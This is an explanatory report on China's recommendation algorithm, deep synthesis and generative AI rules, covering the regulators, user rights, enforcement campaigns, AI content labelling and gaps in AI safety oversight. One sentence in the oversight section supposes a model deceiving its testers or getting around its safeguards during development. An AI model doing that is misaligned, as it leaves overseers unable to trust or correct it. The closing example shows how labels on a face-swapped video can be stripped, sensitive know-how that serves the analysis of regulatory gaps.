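# China's deep synthesis and recommendation algorithm rules and what they mean for AI safety oversight

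## Who makes the rules and what oversight would need

China's government regulates artificial intelligence through binding rules, each written for one family of applications. The recommendation rules, in force since March 2022, govern the algorithms that decide what people see in their apps. The deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, govern media that software generates or alters. The generative AI measures of 2023 then extended the same duties to chatbots and similar services. All three oblige companies to file details of their algorithms with the state, and a public chatbot must now go through that filing system before it can launch in China. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, counted these texts among the first binding national rules on AI anywhere and identified control of information as a central goal of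 all three. Observers disagree about whether a system built for that purpose also helps a state keep dangerous AI in check.

### Feeds, dispatch and synthetic media

A recommendation algorithm chooses what to show a user and in what order. A short-video app, for instance, records which clips a person watched to the end, skipped or liked. It uses that record to estimate how likely the person is to watch each candidate clip, puts the most likely first, and updates the record after every swipe.

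The legal category covers much more than video feeds. Article 2 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), available in English in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists five types of algorithm: generation or synthesis of content, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search filtering, and dispatching and decision-making. The last type includes the software that sets expected waiting times in a food-delivery app, which is Sheehan's example of how broadly the rules apply. Because the list includes generation, these rules overlapped with the deep synthesis rules from the start.

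"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to create or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. One example is a face-swap app that puts the user's face on an actor's body in a film clip. The definition in Article 23, which AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) gives in full, also covers text-to-speech, music generation, image restoration (such as sharpening an old family photograph) and "question-and-answer dialogues". The drafters were mainly worried about deepfakes, but the last phrase brought chatbots into Chinese law shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

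### The Cyberspace Administration of China and its partners

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, led the drafting of all three texts and coordinates their enforcement. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes the CAC as a single institution with two nameplates. It issues rules and fines companies under its state name, and its party name designates it as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. Xi Jinping chairs that commission, and its members include the heads of all the important party and state bodies, the China scholar Rogier Creemers told Kuo (2023) in *In a League of Its Own*. The CAC grew out of the party's propaganda system, and in 2022 its director was also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department.

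The CAC's handling of the ride-hailing company DiDi shows how far the regulator's powers extend. In July 2021, two days after the company raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock exchange, the CAC opened a security review and stopped DiDi from registering new users. A year later it fined DiDi $1.2 billion. It withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so other companies could not tell exactly what had prompted the review. DigiChina also found that, as of August 2022, the CAC published no organisation chart, budget or annual report on information disclosure, although most Chinese administrative agencies do.

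Other agencies co-sign the rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecoms and the technology industry, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, signed all three. The State Administration for Market Regulation, the competition and consumer authority, signed only the recommendation rules, which include provisions on pricing and unfair competition. Four more agencies signed the 2023 measures: the state planning agency, the ministries of education and of science and technology, and the broadcasting regulator. According to Sheehan, the CAC writes the draft and the ministries join when the text is final, which gives them a stake in the rules and adds ways to enforce them.

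Sheehan doubted that the CAC could keep this lead once regulation moved from online content to areas like self-driving cars or frontier AI research, and expected the science ministry to gain influence. The ministry did sign the 2023 measures, which regulate how companies train their models, but that is only weak evidence for the prediction.

### Where the rules rank

Chinese legal texts have a formal order of rank, and the AI rules sit fairly low in it.

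| Instrument | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law |
| State Council regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | The general regulation on internet information services |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Recommendation rules, deep synthesis rules, generative AI measures |
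| National standard | The state's standards bodies | The 2025 safety requirements for generative AI services |

The first three rows follow the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), under which each instrument overrides those below it. A law normally goes through three rounds of deliberation in the Standing Committee, and its draft is open to public comment for at least 30 days. A departmental rule needs a decision by a ministerial meeting and the department head's signature. When a matter falls under two or more departments, they can ask the State Council for a regulation or issue a rule jointly. The CAC and its partners issued joint rules.

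Departmental rules are easier to make, but under Article 91 they must implement some higher text. Without a basis in one, a department may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies or enlarge its own powers. This is why each of the AI rules opens with a list of parent laws, chiefly the three in the table's first row, none of which is specifically about AI.

There is some doubt whether the CAC's rules are departmental rules in the strict sense. Under the older version of the Legislation Law, only State Council agencies could issue these, and DigiChina pointed out that the State Council placed the CAC outside its own system in 2018. The Personal Information Protection Law also refers to provisions of the CAC instead of using the usual term, "departmental rules". A March 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law may have settled the point by letting other bodies "prescribed by law" issue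 such rules. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on the change, gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, another party body with little separate identity as a state agency. However, it does not mention the CAC, and the recommendation and deep synthesis rules were both in force before the amendment. The doubt seems to have had little practical effect. Companies comply, and the ministries that co-signed the rules have undisputed rule-making powers.

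The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a national AI law. More than three years later, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), China still had no such law, and an official of the planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one.

The number of standards, in the bottom row, is by contrast growing quickly. Officials put the number of key AI standards at nearly 200 in August 2026 (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). The Legislation Law does not rank standards, but they can matter a great deal in practice. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes the 2025 safety requirements as the de facto benchmark for large-model filing, the stricter procedure that a public chatbot must complete. An engineer preparing a launch probably spends more time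 with that standard than with the measures above it.

### The public-opinion trigger

The heaviest duties, filing and security assessment, fall only on services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", a phrase that appears in all three texts. Pi and colleagues note that the regulations never explicitly define it. An older CAC regulation, which Creemers (2018) put into English in *Translation*, comes close to defining it. Its Article 2 lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps, along with any other internet service that gives people a channel to express opinions or that could incite the public "to engage in specific activities".

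Almost any service with a large audience fits that last clause. The test is what a service could do, so a company is not exempt just because nobody has used its product to organise a protest. A chatbot that answers questions about current affairs can shape opinion, and an image generator can produce a picture that starts a rumour. Pi and colleagues report that in practice the filing duty applies to all public-facing AI services in China, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces that users can access, wherever the developer built the underlying system. The deep synthesis rules extend the duty to "technical supporters", who provide the technology behind somebody else's product.

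The trigger was made to address destabilising public opinion and online mobilisation, which Creemers described in 2018 as a key element of what the Chinese government meant by cybersecurity. The recommendation rules also provide for grading services by risk, based on their influence on opinion, type of content, number of users, the importance of their data and how much they interfere with what users do. The criteria do not include the computing power behind a model or any measure of what the model could help someone do.

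The generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, reused most of this. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), providers must follow the deep synthesis rules for labelling (Article 12) and the recommendation rules for filing, with the same trigger (Article 17). The main additions concern training data and the people who annotate it. The CAC published a stricter draft alone in April. Six other regulators joined it in issuing the final version in July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This matters for safety because a laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally without being subject to the measures.

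### What oversight of AI safety requires

AI safety oversight is the ability of someone outside a developer to find out whether an AI system could cause serious harm, and to act on the answer. The harms that people in the field worry about most come from dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or evading human control. Oversight of this kind has five elements, and the Chinese texts provide for some more fully than others.

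An overseer first has to know which models exist. A registry of services helps, but it differs from a registry of models because one model can power hundreds of apps, and a model without a public product may not be listed at all.

Somebody has to test a model before its release, since a company cannot easily take back a capability that millions of people already have. The content of the test matters too, because a model can refuse every politically sensitive question and still explain how to break into a hospital's network.

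The third element is documentation of the training data, the training method and the tests that is good enough for an outsider to check the developer's conclusions. Article 19 of the AGORA text requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms during official inspections, so Chinese regulators can at least demand such documentation.

The fourth is incident reporting, so that other companies can learn of a failure at one company. All three Chinese texts require providers to report unlawful or false content they discover. None of them requires a company to tell the authorities that a model deceived its testers or got around its safeguards during development.

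Finally, oversight would need the power to stop a release or withdraw a product, and the Chinese rules are strong on this point. Under Article 21 of the deep synthesis rules, in the AGORA text, authorities that find larger "information security risks" may require a provider to suspend updates, user registration or other services. After the DiDi case, companies are unlikely to contest such an order.

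### Three audiences for transparency

Much of the disagreement about China's system arises because people use the word "transparency" without saying which of at least three possible audiences gets to see the information.

When companies file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), they submit a self-assessment report and detailed technical information, most of which nobody else sees. These filings can support real oversight if officials understand them and ask about the right risks. The rules also require officials to keep commercial secrets, which may make companies more candid but prevents outsiders from checking the officials' work.

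The public, meaning users, journalists and independent researchers, gets a short summary of each filing. The two kinds of transparency can differ widely, as a comparison with Britain shows. Pi and colleagues compare China's registry with the British government's register of its own algorithmic tools. British departments publish their full entries online, but no regulator reviews them, and a department that fails to register a tool can still use it. Chinese authorities review filings and can block a launch, but they publish very little. Pi and colleagues conclude that registers can serve several purposes besides transparency, including approval before launch. They deliberately do not assess how well either register works.

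Other states are the third audience, and the rules were hardly written for them. A foreign government might want to know whether a Chinese company has a model that could help attack a power grid, and what tests of that model found. The generative AI measures encourage international exchanges and Chinese participation in writing international rules, but no article in the three texts provides for sharing filings or test results with anyone abroad. Sheehan argues that outsiders need to understand the constraints and fail-safes on Chinese systems because American and Chinese AI will increasingly interact in financial markets and international airspace. Foreign officials can read the rules in translation, but to learn how a particular model did in its tests, they would have to rely on what Beijing or the company chose to tell them.

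## What the recommendation algorithm rules require

The recommendation rules, the oldest of the three texts, have 35 short articles. Some give users rights against platforms, such as the right to turn off personalised recommendations. Others order platforms to promote content that the Communist Party approves of. The two kinds of rule are hard to separate. In DigiChina's translation of the final text, a single sentence of Article 11 requires platforms to provide for both "manual intervention and autonomous user choice".

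The five types of algorithm in Article 2 range from those that run video feeds to those that dispatch couriers, so the drafters wrote general duties to cover them all, and some of these duties fit better than others.

### Promoting mainstream values

Article 6 requires platforms to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Communist Party phrase for upbeat content that supports the official line. Article 11 lists the places where mainstream content must appear, including front pages, hot search lists and pop-up windows. A platform therefore cannot fill these slots based on clicks alone, and its staff must be able to add or remove items by hand.

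Other articles restrict the content and user data available to the algorithm. Only licensed services may provide news, and they may not pass on news from outlets that the state has not approved (Article 13). Platforms must delete unlawful information and report it (Article 9). Article 10 forbids them to record keywords from unlawful or "harmful" information among a user's interests, so they may not use someone's reading on a forbidden subject to recommend more of it.

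Article 14 bans fake accounts and fake likes. It also forbids platforms to hide information, rig topic lists or control hot searches in ways that influence public opinion or evade supervision. A platform that moves an official story to the top of its hot search list is also controlling hot searches, so Article 14 is compatible with Article 11 only if it covers manipulation for a company's own ends or a paying client's, and not the intervention that Article 11 demands. The drafters apparently accepted manual control of what people see, provided the state directs it.

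*今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (李, 雷 and 周, 2025) reports that Wang Gaofei, chief executive of the microblogging platform Weibo, told a forum in March 2025 that media outlets were the source of 96% of the current-affairs topics on Weibo's hot search list in 2024. Weibo also lets these outlets tag their posts, for example as an "official response", and gives tagged original posts extra weight in its recommendations. A bureau of the CAC hosted the forum, so Wang had reason to present a high figure. Without a figure from before 2022, we also can't tell how much the rules contributed to it. Still, a list whose current-affairs topics come almost entirely from media outlets is close to what Article 11 requires.

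### Rights for users and protected groups

Article 8 requires platforms to review their models, data and results regularly, and bans models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. It does not define addiction or set any limit on time or spending. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a 2022 article by a Chinese IT professional, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why the rule is hard to enforce. An inspector who finds a banned post knows at once that a platform's checks have failed, but the effects of a recommendation algorithm show up only in statistics on many people over a long time.

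Article 16 requires platforms to tell users clearly about their recommendation services and publish the services' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. More than three years after this duty took effect, Beijing's internet regulator ordered the platforms it supervises to publish this information, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025).

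Article 17 requires platforms to offer either recommendations that ignore the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. If the user turns recommendations off, the platform must stop them at once. Because the platform chooses which option to offer, a video app can keep showing a feed to someone who has opted out, as long as it orders the clips by something like general popularity. Personalisation stays on until the user opts out. The article also lets users delete the tags a platform has attached to them, such as "new parent" or "likes horror films". If an algorithm has a major influence on a user's rights and interests, the platform must provide an explanation and bears liability under the law.

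Four further articles protect particular groups:

- **Minors (Article 18).** Platforms must develop modes suited to minors, and may not push content that could lead them to imitate dangerous behaviour or use algorithms to get them addicted to the internet.
- **The elderly (Article 19).** Services must take account of what older people need when they travel, see a doctor or shop, and platforms must watch for fraud.
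- **Workers (Article 20).** Platforms that dispatch workers must protect their pay and rest, and must improve the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay, set working time and decide rewards and penalties.
- **Consumers (Article 21).** Platforms may not use a customer's preferences or buying habits to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms.

Compared with the public draft, the final rules add the article on the elderly and a ban on anti-competitive uses of algorithms (Article 15), but omit a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from Article 10. Users who find such tags can remove them, but the rules don't expressly forbid platforms from creating them.

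### Small fines and other sanctions

Under Article 31, authorities first issue a warning or public criticism and set a deadline for correction. They impose a fine only if the company refuses to make the correction or the circumstances are grave, and fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). Article 31 applies only where no law or State Council regulation already provides a penalty. Article 32 refers breaches of the remaining duties to other laws and rules.

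| Duty | Articles | Where the penalty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety systems, regular reviews, no addictive models | 7, 8 | Article 31 |
| Databases for spotting harmful content, labels on synthetic content, limits on user tags | 9 (first paragraph), 10 | Article 31 |
| No fake accounts or rigged rankings | 14 | Article 31 |
| Notice, off switch, tag deletion, explanation, complaints | 16, 17, 22 | Article 31 |
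| Filing and display of the filing number | 24, 26 | Article 31 |
| Mainstream values, removal of unlawful content, news licences | 6, 9 (second paragraph), 11, 13 | Other laws and rules |
| Fair competition | 15 | Other laws and rules |
| Minors, the elderly, workers, consumers | 18 to 21 | Other laws and rules |
| Security assessment, cooperation with inspectors | 27, 28 (second paragraph) | Other laws and rules |

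No large platform would change a profitable algorithm to avoid a fine of $14,000. But under the same article, authorities who impose the fine also suspend the company's "information updates", and a video app that cannot add new clips for a week loses far more than the fine. Penalties outside these rules can also be much larger, such as the $1.2 billion fine on DiDi.

Article 32's reference to other laws helps only if those laws are clear, and for platform workers they often are not. *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*, a 2026 article in a Shanghai University of Finance and Economics journal, cites research that traces overwork in these jobs mainly to unclear labour standards and weak protection.

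### A food delivery under the rules

Suppose a delivery app offers a bowl of noodles to a new customer for 22 yuan and the same bowl to a regular customer, who never compares prices, for 26. The app picks a rider, gives him 30 minutes to deliver it, pays him 5 yuan and deducts 2 if he is late.

The app uses at least two of the five types of algorithm. Personalised recommendation chose which restaurants each customer saw, and a dispatching algorithm chose the rider. The app must explain the basic workings of both (Article 16).

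A regular customer who is charged 4 yuan more than new customers can switch off personalised recommendations and delete a tag like "does not compare prices", if he finds it (Article 17). His best argument against the higher price is Article 21, because the app used his buying habits to set it. But the article bans only *unreasonable* differences, and the company can describe the lower price as a welcome discount for new customers. He may never complain, since he sees only his own price. The right to an explanation probably does not help him either, because 4 yuan is hardly a "major influence" on his interests.

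The rules give the rider less protection. Article 20 requires the platform to protect his pay and rest, but it sets no minimum rate, maximum shift or minimum time for a delivery, so the deduction for lateness is not clearly a breach. Article 17 gives its rights to "users", and the rules do not settle whether a rider is one. Even if he is, switching off the dispatch algorithm would be of little use to him, because he would get no orders.

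The rules' sanctions match the harms poorly. A regulator can fine the company under Article 31 for hiding the off switch, but needs another law to punish it for the price difference or the rider's treatment.

### Who uses the off switch, and what happens then

The best measurement of what personalisation is worth to a platform comes from an experiment on 555,800 Alibaba customers, reported by Sun, Yuan and colleagues in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2024). For a randomly chosen group, the home page stopped using personal data, such as past clicks and purchases, to recommend products. A control group kept the normal page. Without personal data, the click rate on recommended products was 75% lower and the value of purchases was 81% lower, according to *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary by USC Marshall, the business school where Sun taught.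 The 81% figure probably covers only sales that began with the home-page recommendations, since customers could presumably still search for what they wanted.

The algorithm also recommended a narrower range of products when it had no personal data. Sellers of unusual goods lost the most, while large, well-known merchants were affected little. Among customers, the effect was strongest for women, newcomers to the site and people in smaller cities and towns.

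The study simulated regulation and did not test Article 17 itself. Sun and colleagues finished a working paper in January 2020, two years before the rules took effect. They also removed personalisation for randomly chosen people, whereas those who look for an off switch presumably care less about recommendations than most. Three of the five authors worked at Alibaba, which had an interest in showing that such regulation is expensive. Even so, the effects are large enough to explain why a platform would prefer that its customers not find the switch.

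The major apps had all added a switch to turn off personalised recommendations by the time the rules took effect. In 2022, an IT professional whose article CSIS translated looked for these switches and tested those of the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping site Taobao. He knew what he was looking for but still needed some time to find the switch in several apps. He suggested that regulators require platforms to ask permission before they personalise anything. One man's search through a few apps is thin evidence, but it is consistent with platforms' incentive to make the switch hard to find.

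Figures on how many people opt out are scarce. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, guessed in an interview with Project Syndicate that most Chinese consumers would not opt out, either because they would not bother or did not know they could. She contrasted this with Apple, which asked iPhone users directly about tracking and saw 84% opt out. The wording of the question and the default setting matter a great deal, and Article 17 leaves both to the platforms.

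*How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) describes a Peking University trial of what would make people turn off personalized recommendations on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The researchers planned to divide 1,200 users into three equal groups. One group would first read that turning off the recommendations helps against overuse, another that it broadens the information people see, and the third would read something irrelevant. The researchers would then use screenshots of the settings page to check who had turned them off. The registry entry lists no results.

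An earlier experiment tested whether people's habits change without the algorithm. Between May and July 2022, one group logged out of their Douyin accounts so that the algorithm could not personalise their feed, and another gave up Douyin completely (Gao, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, 2022). *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports that after four weeks, the logged-out group used Douyin significantly less than a control group and said they worked or studied more efficiently. Those who had given up Douyin went back to their old habits, and their mental health was somewhat worse.

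These results support the idea behind Article 8, that personalisation contributes to compulsive use. They give less support to the official worry about "information cocoons", feeds so narrow that people see only views they already hold. Political or social opinions were no less polarised in either group. But four weeks may be too short for opinions to shift, and logging out is a less targeted step than using the switch.

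In November 2026 even state media complained that little had changed. *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?* (彭, 2026) collects two commentaries on Hongguo, a short-drama app owned by Douyin's parent company ByteDance, whose users watch an average of 150 minutes a day. Pan Gaofeng of the *Xinmin Evening News* wrote that the rules already ban addictive models and require an off switch, and that the problem is the gap between the rules and the products. He wanted the switch on the first screen. Jin Taiyan noted that Hongguo had dropped a scheme that rewarded viewing time with credits and had added reminders to rest. The scheme directly encouraged people to keep watching, yet Hongguo was able to run it while Article 8 was in force.

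### Campaigns against platform algorithms

Where the articles are vague, the CAC has often worked through campaigns, in which it gives platforms a list of faults and a deadline. On 12 November 2024, the CAC and the three other agencies that signed the rules ordered a campaign on platform algorithms. *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* (蔡, 2025), a law firm's guide for companies, lists the campaign's targets, including repetitive recommendations, manipulated rankings, violations of delivery workers' rights and higher prices for loyal customers. The order came with a checklist that made the 2022 articles more concrete.

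Companies had until the end of December to examine and correct themselves. Their results were to be verified in January, with a deeper assessment by 14 February, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* (2024). Like the rules, the campaign had two purposes. Li (2024), in *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms*, described it as an effort against unfair pricing that would also force companies to promote "healthy content".

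Riders' conditions had been a public issue since 2020, when the journalist Lai Youxuan published an article on delivery riders "trapped in the system" after more than six months of fieldwork. The article went viral, according to *控制之外* (2025), an essay on platform labour. Lai described riders who sped up to meet the algorithm's deadlines and feared bad reviews. The Shanghai article found a related pattern among ride-hailing drivers, who stay online longer, accept badly paid trips and work for good ratings to keep their standing in the dispatch algorithm. Drivers call this *yanghao*, or "nurturing the account".

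Platforms did announce changes. 王 (2025) reported in *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明* that the food-delivery company Meituan published eight measures in 2025 on matters like rider fatigue and order allocation, and told the *Securities Times* it would phase out deductions for late deliveries by the end of that year. Weibo began adding short explanations to items on its hot search list.

The official trade unions negotiated with 15 leading platforms. 易 (2025) reported in *多家平台算法协议逐步取消“超时扣款”* for the *People's Daily* that seven of them, including DiDi and the delivery service Ele.me, had signed agreements on their algorithms by mid-September 2025. Several agreements set pay no lower than the local hourly minimum wage, a numerical standard of the kind Article 20 lacks. They also added allowances for bad weather and promised to phase out late fines. The unions expected the full set of agreements to cover more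 than 20 million workers.

In January 2026, the CAC followed with a trial "negative list" of forbidden practices for food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping and travel. In early February, it pressed 19 major platforms to fix the problems on the list, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026). By May, 14 platforms had carried out 63 measures and made 139 commitments, as TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reports.

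Some of the commitments are much more specific than the 2022 text. Several platforms promised not to allocate orders by a worker's gender, age or record of accepting earlier orders, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). If they keep the last promise, drivers will have one less reason to nurture their accounts. The platforms also promised not to charge people different prices for the same product under the same conditions because of their browsing history, spending record or willingness to pay. This would settle the case of the 26-yuan noodles more clearly than Article 21 does, although the company could still argue that a first order is a different condition.

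The CAC also reported that platforms had largely abolished fines for late deliveries. The company, the unions and the regulator have all described this change over about a year, which makes it fairly credible, but all three had promised it and none is neutral. The change may also matter less to riders than it seems. Meituan described its plan as a move from penalties to incentives, and a rider who loses a 2-yuan bonus for being late is no better off than one who pays a 2-yuan fine. Judging whether the work has become easier requires independent data on earnings, delivery times and accidents, not just a count of measures and commitments.

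The regulator acknowledged in May that some platforms had corrected only selected problems or would not change until their competitors did. Moving first is difficult because a delivery company that gives riders more time loses customers to one that does not. A rule that binds every company ought to solve this, and one had existed since March 2022, but the platforms evidently did not expect the CAC to enforce it equally.

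### The revision of the parent regulation

The government does not appear to have amended the recommendation rules since they took effect, but they may change as a result of revisions to the general regulation on internet information services, one of the texts on which they are based. In July 2026 the CAC released a draft revision of that regulation, which the ministries for industry and public security had helped to write, for a second round of comment ending on 2 August, according to the CAC's notice (2026).

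The draft has 94 articles and a new section on "intelligent information services". It would forbid companies from forcing these services on users. In wording close to Article 14, it would also forbid them from using algorithms to disrupt online opinion or evade supervision. It would strengthen protections for platform workers too, according to Yicai's summary (2026). 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports that companies could be blacklisted for serious violations, which would restrict them or bar them from the industry.

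As a State Council regulation, the revised text would rank above the recommendation rules. Under Article 31, its penalties would then replace the 10,000 to 100,000 yuan fine wherever both apply.

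## What the deep synthesis rules require and how labelling works

The deep synthesis rules cover how content is made, while the recommendation rules mostly govern who sees it. Face-swapping and voice-cloning tools let almost anyone produce a convincing fake, so the drafters placed duties on the company that runs a tool, the company that supplies its technology and the person who uses it, and required labels on the output. The 2022 text gives little detail about the form of these labels. New measures and a technical standard specify it, down to the height of the lettering, but they came into force only in September 2025.

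### Providers, technical supporters and users

In the AGORA text of Article 23, a provider offers a deep synthesis service, a technical supporter supplies the technology behind it, and a user makes, copies, publishes or sends content with it. If a start-up builds a face-swap app on a model rented from a larger company, the start-up is the provider and the larger company is the technical supporter. A company that runs an app on its own model is presumably both.

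| Who | Main duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Verify users' identities, review inputs and outputs, correct rumours, handle complaints, label the output | 7 to 12, 16, 17 |
| Provider and technical supporter | Manage training data, remind users to obtain consent for edited faces and voices, assess sensitive tools | 14, 15 |
| Provider and user | Produce and spread no fake news | 6 |
| App store | Check a service's security assessment and filing, and remove services that break the rules | 13 |
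| Everyone | Make no unlawful content, leave labels in place | 6, 18 |

Providers must verify users' real identities before letting them publish anything (Article 9). They can do so with a mobile phone number, an identity card, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service.

Article 10 requires deep synthesis providers to review what users put in and what the tool produces, by software or by hand. They must keep a database of features that identify unlawful content and the looser category of "negative" content, and store the logs. When they find such content, they must deal with it, report it to the authorities and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. Because the review covers inputs, an uploaded photograph or a typed request can lead to action against a user even if nobody else sees the result.

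If someone uses a service to spread false information, the provider must correct and report it (Article 11). This duty suits a social platform better than a face-swap app, because people who saw a fake made with the app probably saw it elsewhere. The article does not specify how the app's operator should reach them.

When a tool edits faces or voices, Article 14 requires the provider and the technical supporter to prompt the user to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent, but it does not require anyone to check that the user did so. A pop-up with an "I agree" button would seem to satisfy the rule.

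Article 15 requires security assessments of tools that generate or edit faces, voices and other biometric information, and of tools that generate or edit objects or scenes that might involve national security, "the nation's image" or the public interest. The same duty therefore covers a voice cloner that could help a fraudster and an image generator that could embarrass the government. The company may do the assessment itself or hire a professional body, and the article sets no standard for passing. This assessment is separate from the filing and the assessment that Articles 19 and 20 require of public-opinion services.

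Unlike the recommendation rules, the deep synthesis rules set no fines of their own. Article 22 refers every breach to other laws, with heavier penalties if the consequences are serious, and leaves the worst cases to the police and the criminal courts.

### The technical mark and the conspicuous label

Providers must attach a technical mark to everything that users generate or edit with their services, and the mark must not interfere with use (Article 16). They must also keep logs, so that the mark can be traced to a record of who made the file.

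Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where content might confuse or mislead the public. It lists dialogue and writing that imitate a person, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic immersive scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. An app that sharpens old family photographs probably does not need the label, so its provider only has to offer a labelling function and tell users that they may use it. Article 18 forbids anyone to delete, alter or hide the mark or the label by technical means.

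The deep synthesis rules did not set a standard format for labels. An app could write its label in its own code, and a video platform that received the file would have had no way to read the label and no duty under these rules to look for it. China's labelling requirement stayed in this form for more than two and a half years.

### Exact duties since September 2025

In March 2025, the CAC and three other regulators issued the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, to take effect on 1 September. A mandatory national standard with the same start date, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), sets out the technical details. Mandatory standards have nearly the authority of a law or regulation, according to *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a full translation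 with commentary by the newsletter Geopolitechs.

The measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which sit in the file's data. Services that fall under the first paragraph of Article 17 of the deep synthesis rules must add explicit labels, and the standard specifies them by medium:

- **Text** carries a notice at the beginning, at the end or somewhere in the middle. A small raised "AI" is enough.
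- **Images** carry a notice at an edge or corner, in lettering at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. It must contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and a word for "generated" or "synthesised".
- **Video** carries the same kind of notice on its opening frame, for at least two seconds. On a vertical phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the lettering has to be at least 54 pixels high.
- **Audio** carries a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

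The implicit label goes into the file's metadata, descriptive information that viewers don't normally see. It records whether the content is AI-generated, which company produced it, a unique number for the item, and the platform that last distributed it. Providers may also embed a digital watermark in the picture or sound itself, but they don't have to.

Platforms now have to look for these labels when someone posts a file. Article 6 of the measures sets out what they must do with the result, and the standard gives a matching value for the metadata:

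| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Value in the file |
|---|---|---|
| A metadata label | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No metadata label, but the user declares the content as AI-generated | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | Nothing | None |

App stores must ask developers whether their apps provide generative AI and, if so, check their labelling materials (Article 7). Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. The measures also extend the old ban on removing labels to forging them and supplying tools to remove them (Article 10).

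Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC bureau responsible for technical rules, explained the main design choices in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The drafters knew that watermarks are more robust than metadata, but judged them too difficult for the many small and medium-sized platforms. They required the file to record only the last platform, not the whole chain, to save storage and processing costs. They also decided against a general duty to detect AI-generated content, and relied on users' declarations and any traces platforms happen to identify. These are reasonable ways to get thousands of companies to comply quickly, but they also account for most of the places where a label can disappear.

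### One face-swapped video

Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports on 14 cases that the police published in August 2026. In one, a man in Hechi, in southern China, used AI tools to make fake videos of a car crash involving a branded vehicle and the head of a company, hoping to attract followers. Suppose someone now tries something similar with a face-swap app.

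A user who has registered with his phone number uploads two files to a video-generation app: a clip of a friend standing beside a wrecked car and a photograph of a car company's chief executive. The app reminds him to get the executive's consent, and he taps a button to continue. The app's review software compares the photograph with a database of faces. If the executive is not in the database, the app makes the video and shows "AI-generated" in the corner for the first two seconds. It also writes the value 1, the app's identifying code and an item number into the video's metadata.

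The visible label may be the first to go, and its removal can be legal. Under Article 9 of the labelling measures, any user can ask the provider for a copy without it. The provider may agree once its service agreement has made clear that the user is now responsible for labelling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Film-makers and advertisers have good reasons to want unlabelled copies, but the article does not limit the option to them. If the provider refuses, the user can cut the first two seconds of the video or crop the corner to remove the label. The measures forbid malicious removal, but any video-editing software can do it.

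The metadata label is still in the file's header at this point, but a screen recording of the video would be a new file without the label. Some editing programs and messaging services also discard metadata when they compress a file. A watermark in the picture would be more likely to survive, but the app may not have added one.

He could also have avoided both labels by running a freely available model on his own computer. The measures require companies that provide services to the public to add the labels, and no such company is involved when someone runs a model at home.

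He then posts the video on Douyin. The platform finds no metadata label and asks him to declare whether he used AI, but he makes no declaration. Only the third row of the table can still apply. If Douyin's software detects something odd about the face, viewers see a warning that the video is suspected of being AI-generated. Otherwise, the crash video appears without a warning.

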